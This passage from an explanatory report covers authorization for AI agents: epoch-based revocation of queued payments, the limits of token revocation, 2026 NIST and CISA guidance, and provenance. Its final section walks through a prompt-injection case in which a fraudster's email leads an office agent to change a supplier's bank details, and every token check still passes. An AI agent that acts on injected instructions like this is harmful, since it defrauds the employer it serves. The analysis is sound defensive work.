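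Suppose the treasurer allows an agent to make payments of up to £5,000, and the current epoch is 41. At 14:00, the agent gets approval for a £3,000 payment, which is marked "41" and placed in a queue. At 14:05, the treasurer reduces the limit to £1,000, and the epoch becomes 42. When the payment program reaches the item at 14:10, it rejects the payment because the epoch number is out of date. The agent can ask again, but the new request has to meet the £1,000 limit.

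The epoch can also change without anyone editing a permission. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's authority depends on evidence that it performs well in certain market conditions. If the market moves outside those conditions, the system can cut the agent's limits and reject orders already waiting in the queue. A separate version number can cover conditions for one action, such as a manager's approval.

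If the treasurer changes the limit between the check and the payment, the program might still send a payment that it should have refused. To close this gap, the payment system must check the number and make the payment as one indivisible step, which not every system can do. Shajari's tests show that this implementation of the design can work in one setting, a simulated trading system, where it rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker.

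Revoking a token doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may keep a saved copy of a document after losing access to the original. A service may also carry out an action but fail to confirm it. If the agent then tries again, it could send the same payment twice. To end a task safely, the operator therefore needs a record of the task's tokens, sub-agents, queued actions, saved data and unconfirmed requests.

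Revocation is harder still across companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can shut everything down by itself only in the first. In the other two, it depends on others to cooperate, as Composio did when it could not cancel certain tokens at Google.

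### Official guidance in 2026

Government agencies published a good deal about agent identity in 2026, but the publications described here are advice or requests for comment. The word "must" in the MCP rules marks a requirement for conforming to the protocol, not a legal duty.

The most specific guidance concerns tokens in general. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines, produced with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). These recommendations cover much of what went wrong in the thefts from Drift and Context.ai, whether or not an agent was involved.

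NIST's work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to test how existing identity standards apply to agents. Besides OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, they are considering SCIM, which could create and remove an agent's accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents permissions as a graph.

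Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, such as how to handle delegation, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. The proposed project covers agents inside companies but not those from untrusted outside sources, so the supplier's agent that contacts the clerk's company would be out of scope at first.

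The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), lists a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project is still asking for comments. It plans to produce a final practice guide with a working example, which would be better evidence than a specification because engineers would have had to make the parts work together. Meanwhile, NIST has published posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October.

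On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released broader guidance on the careful adoption of agents. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

Industry has produced its own advice, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026). A company could make any of this advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. That might be the quickest way to get refresh tokens replaced or sub-agents cancelled properly, because a customer can demand these things before the standards are finished.

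### A valid token for an injected request

Suppose every service follows these protocols perfectly, and the clerk asks her agent to update supplier records from the month's mail. Her employer issues a token that names her, the agent, the task and the finance system. The token allows edits to supplier records for fifteen minutes and works only with the agent's key.

One supplier really has changed banks. A fraudster pretending to be another supplier asks for the same kind of change. The agent makes two calls:

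| What the finance system checks | Genuine change | Fraudulent change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Clerk | Clerk |
| Agent | Office agent | Office agent |
| Task | Update supplier records | Update supplier records |
| Audience | Finance system | Finance system |
| Time | Before expiry | Before expiry |
| Agent's signature | Valid | Valid |
| New bank details | In the call | In the call |

The calls contain different account numbers, and nothing in the token shows which number is right, because the login service issued the token before the agent opened any mail. The agent's signature doesn't show this either, because it proves only that the agent made the call, and the agent made both calls.

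A token that specified the exact account number would stop the fraud, but someone would first have to verify the number. That is practical for a large payment that a person reviews anyway, but much less so for forty routine messages. A field for the agent's purpose wouldn't help if the model filled it in after reading the mail.

The missing information is provenance, and Booth and colleagues list provenance tracking as a possible subject of the NCCoE's project. The orchestration layer could attach a signed label to each call showing, for example, that the account number came from an outside email. But the finance system would have to trust those labels, and an intruder who controlled the orchestration layer could attach false ones.
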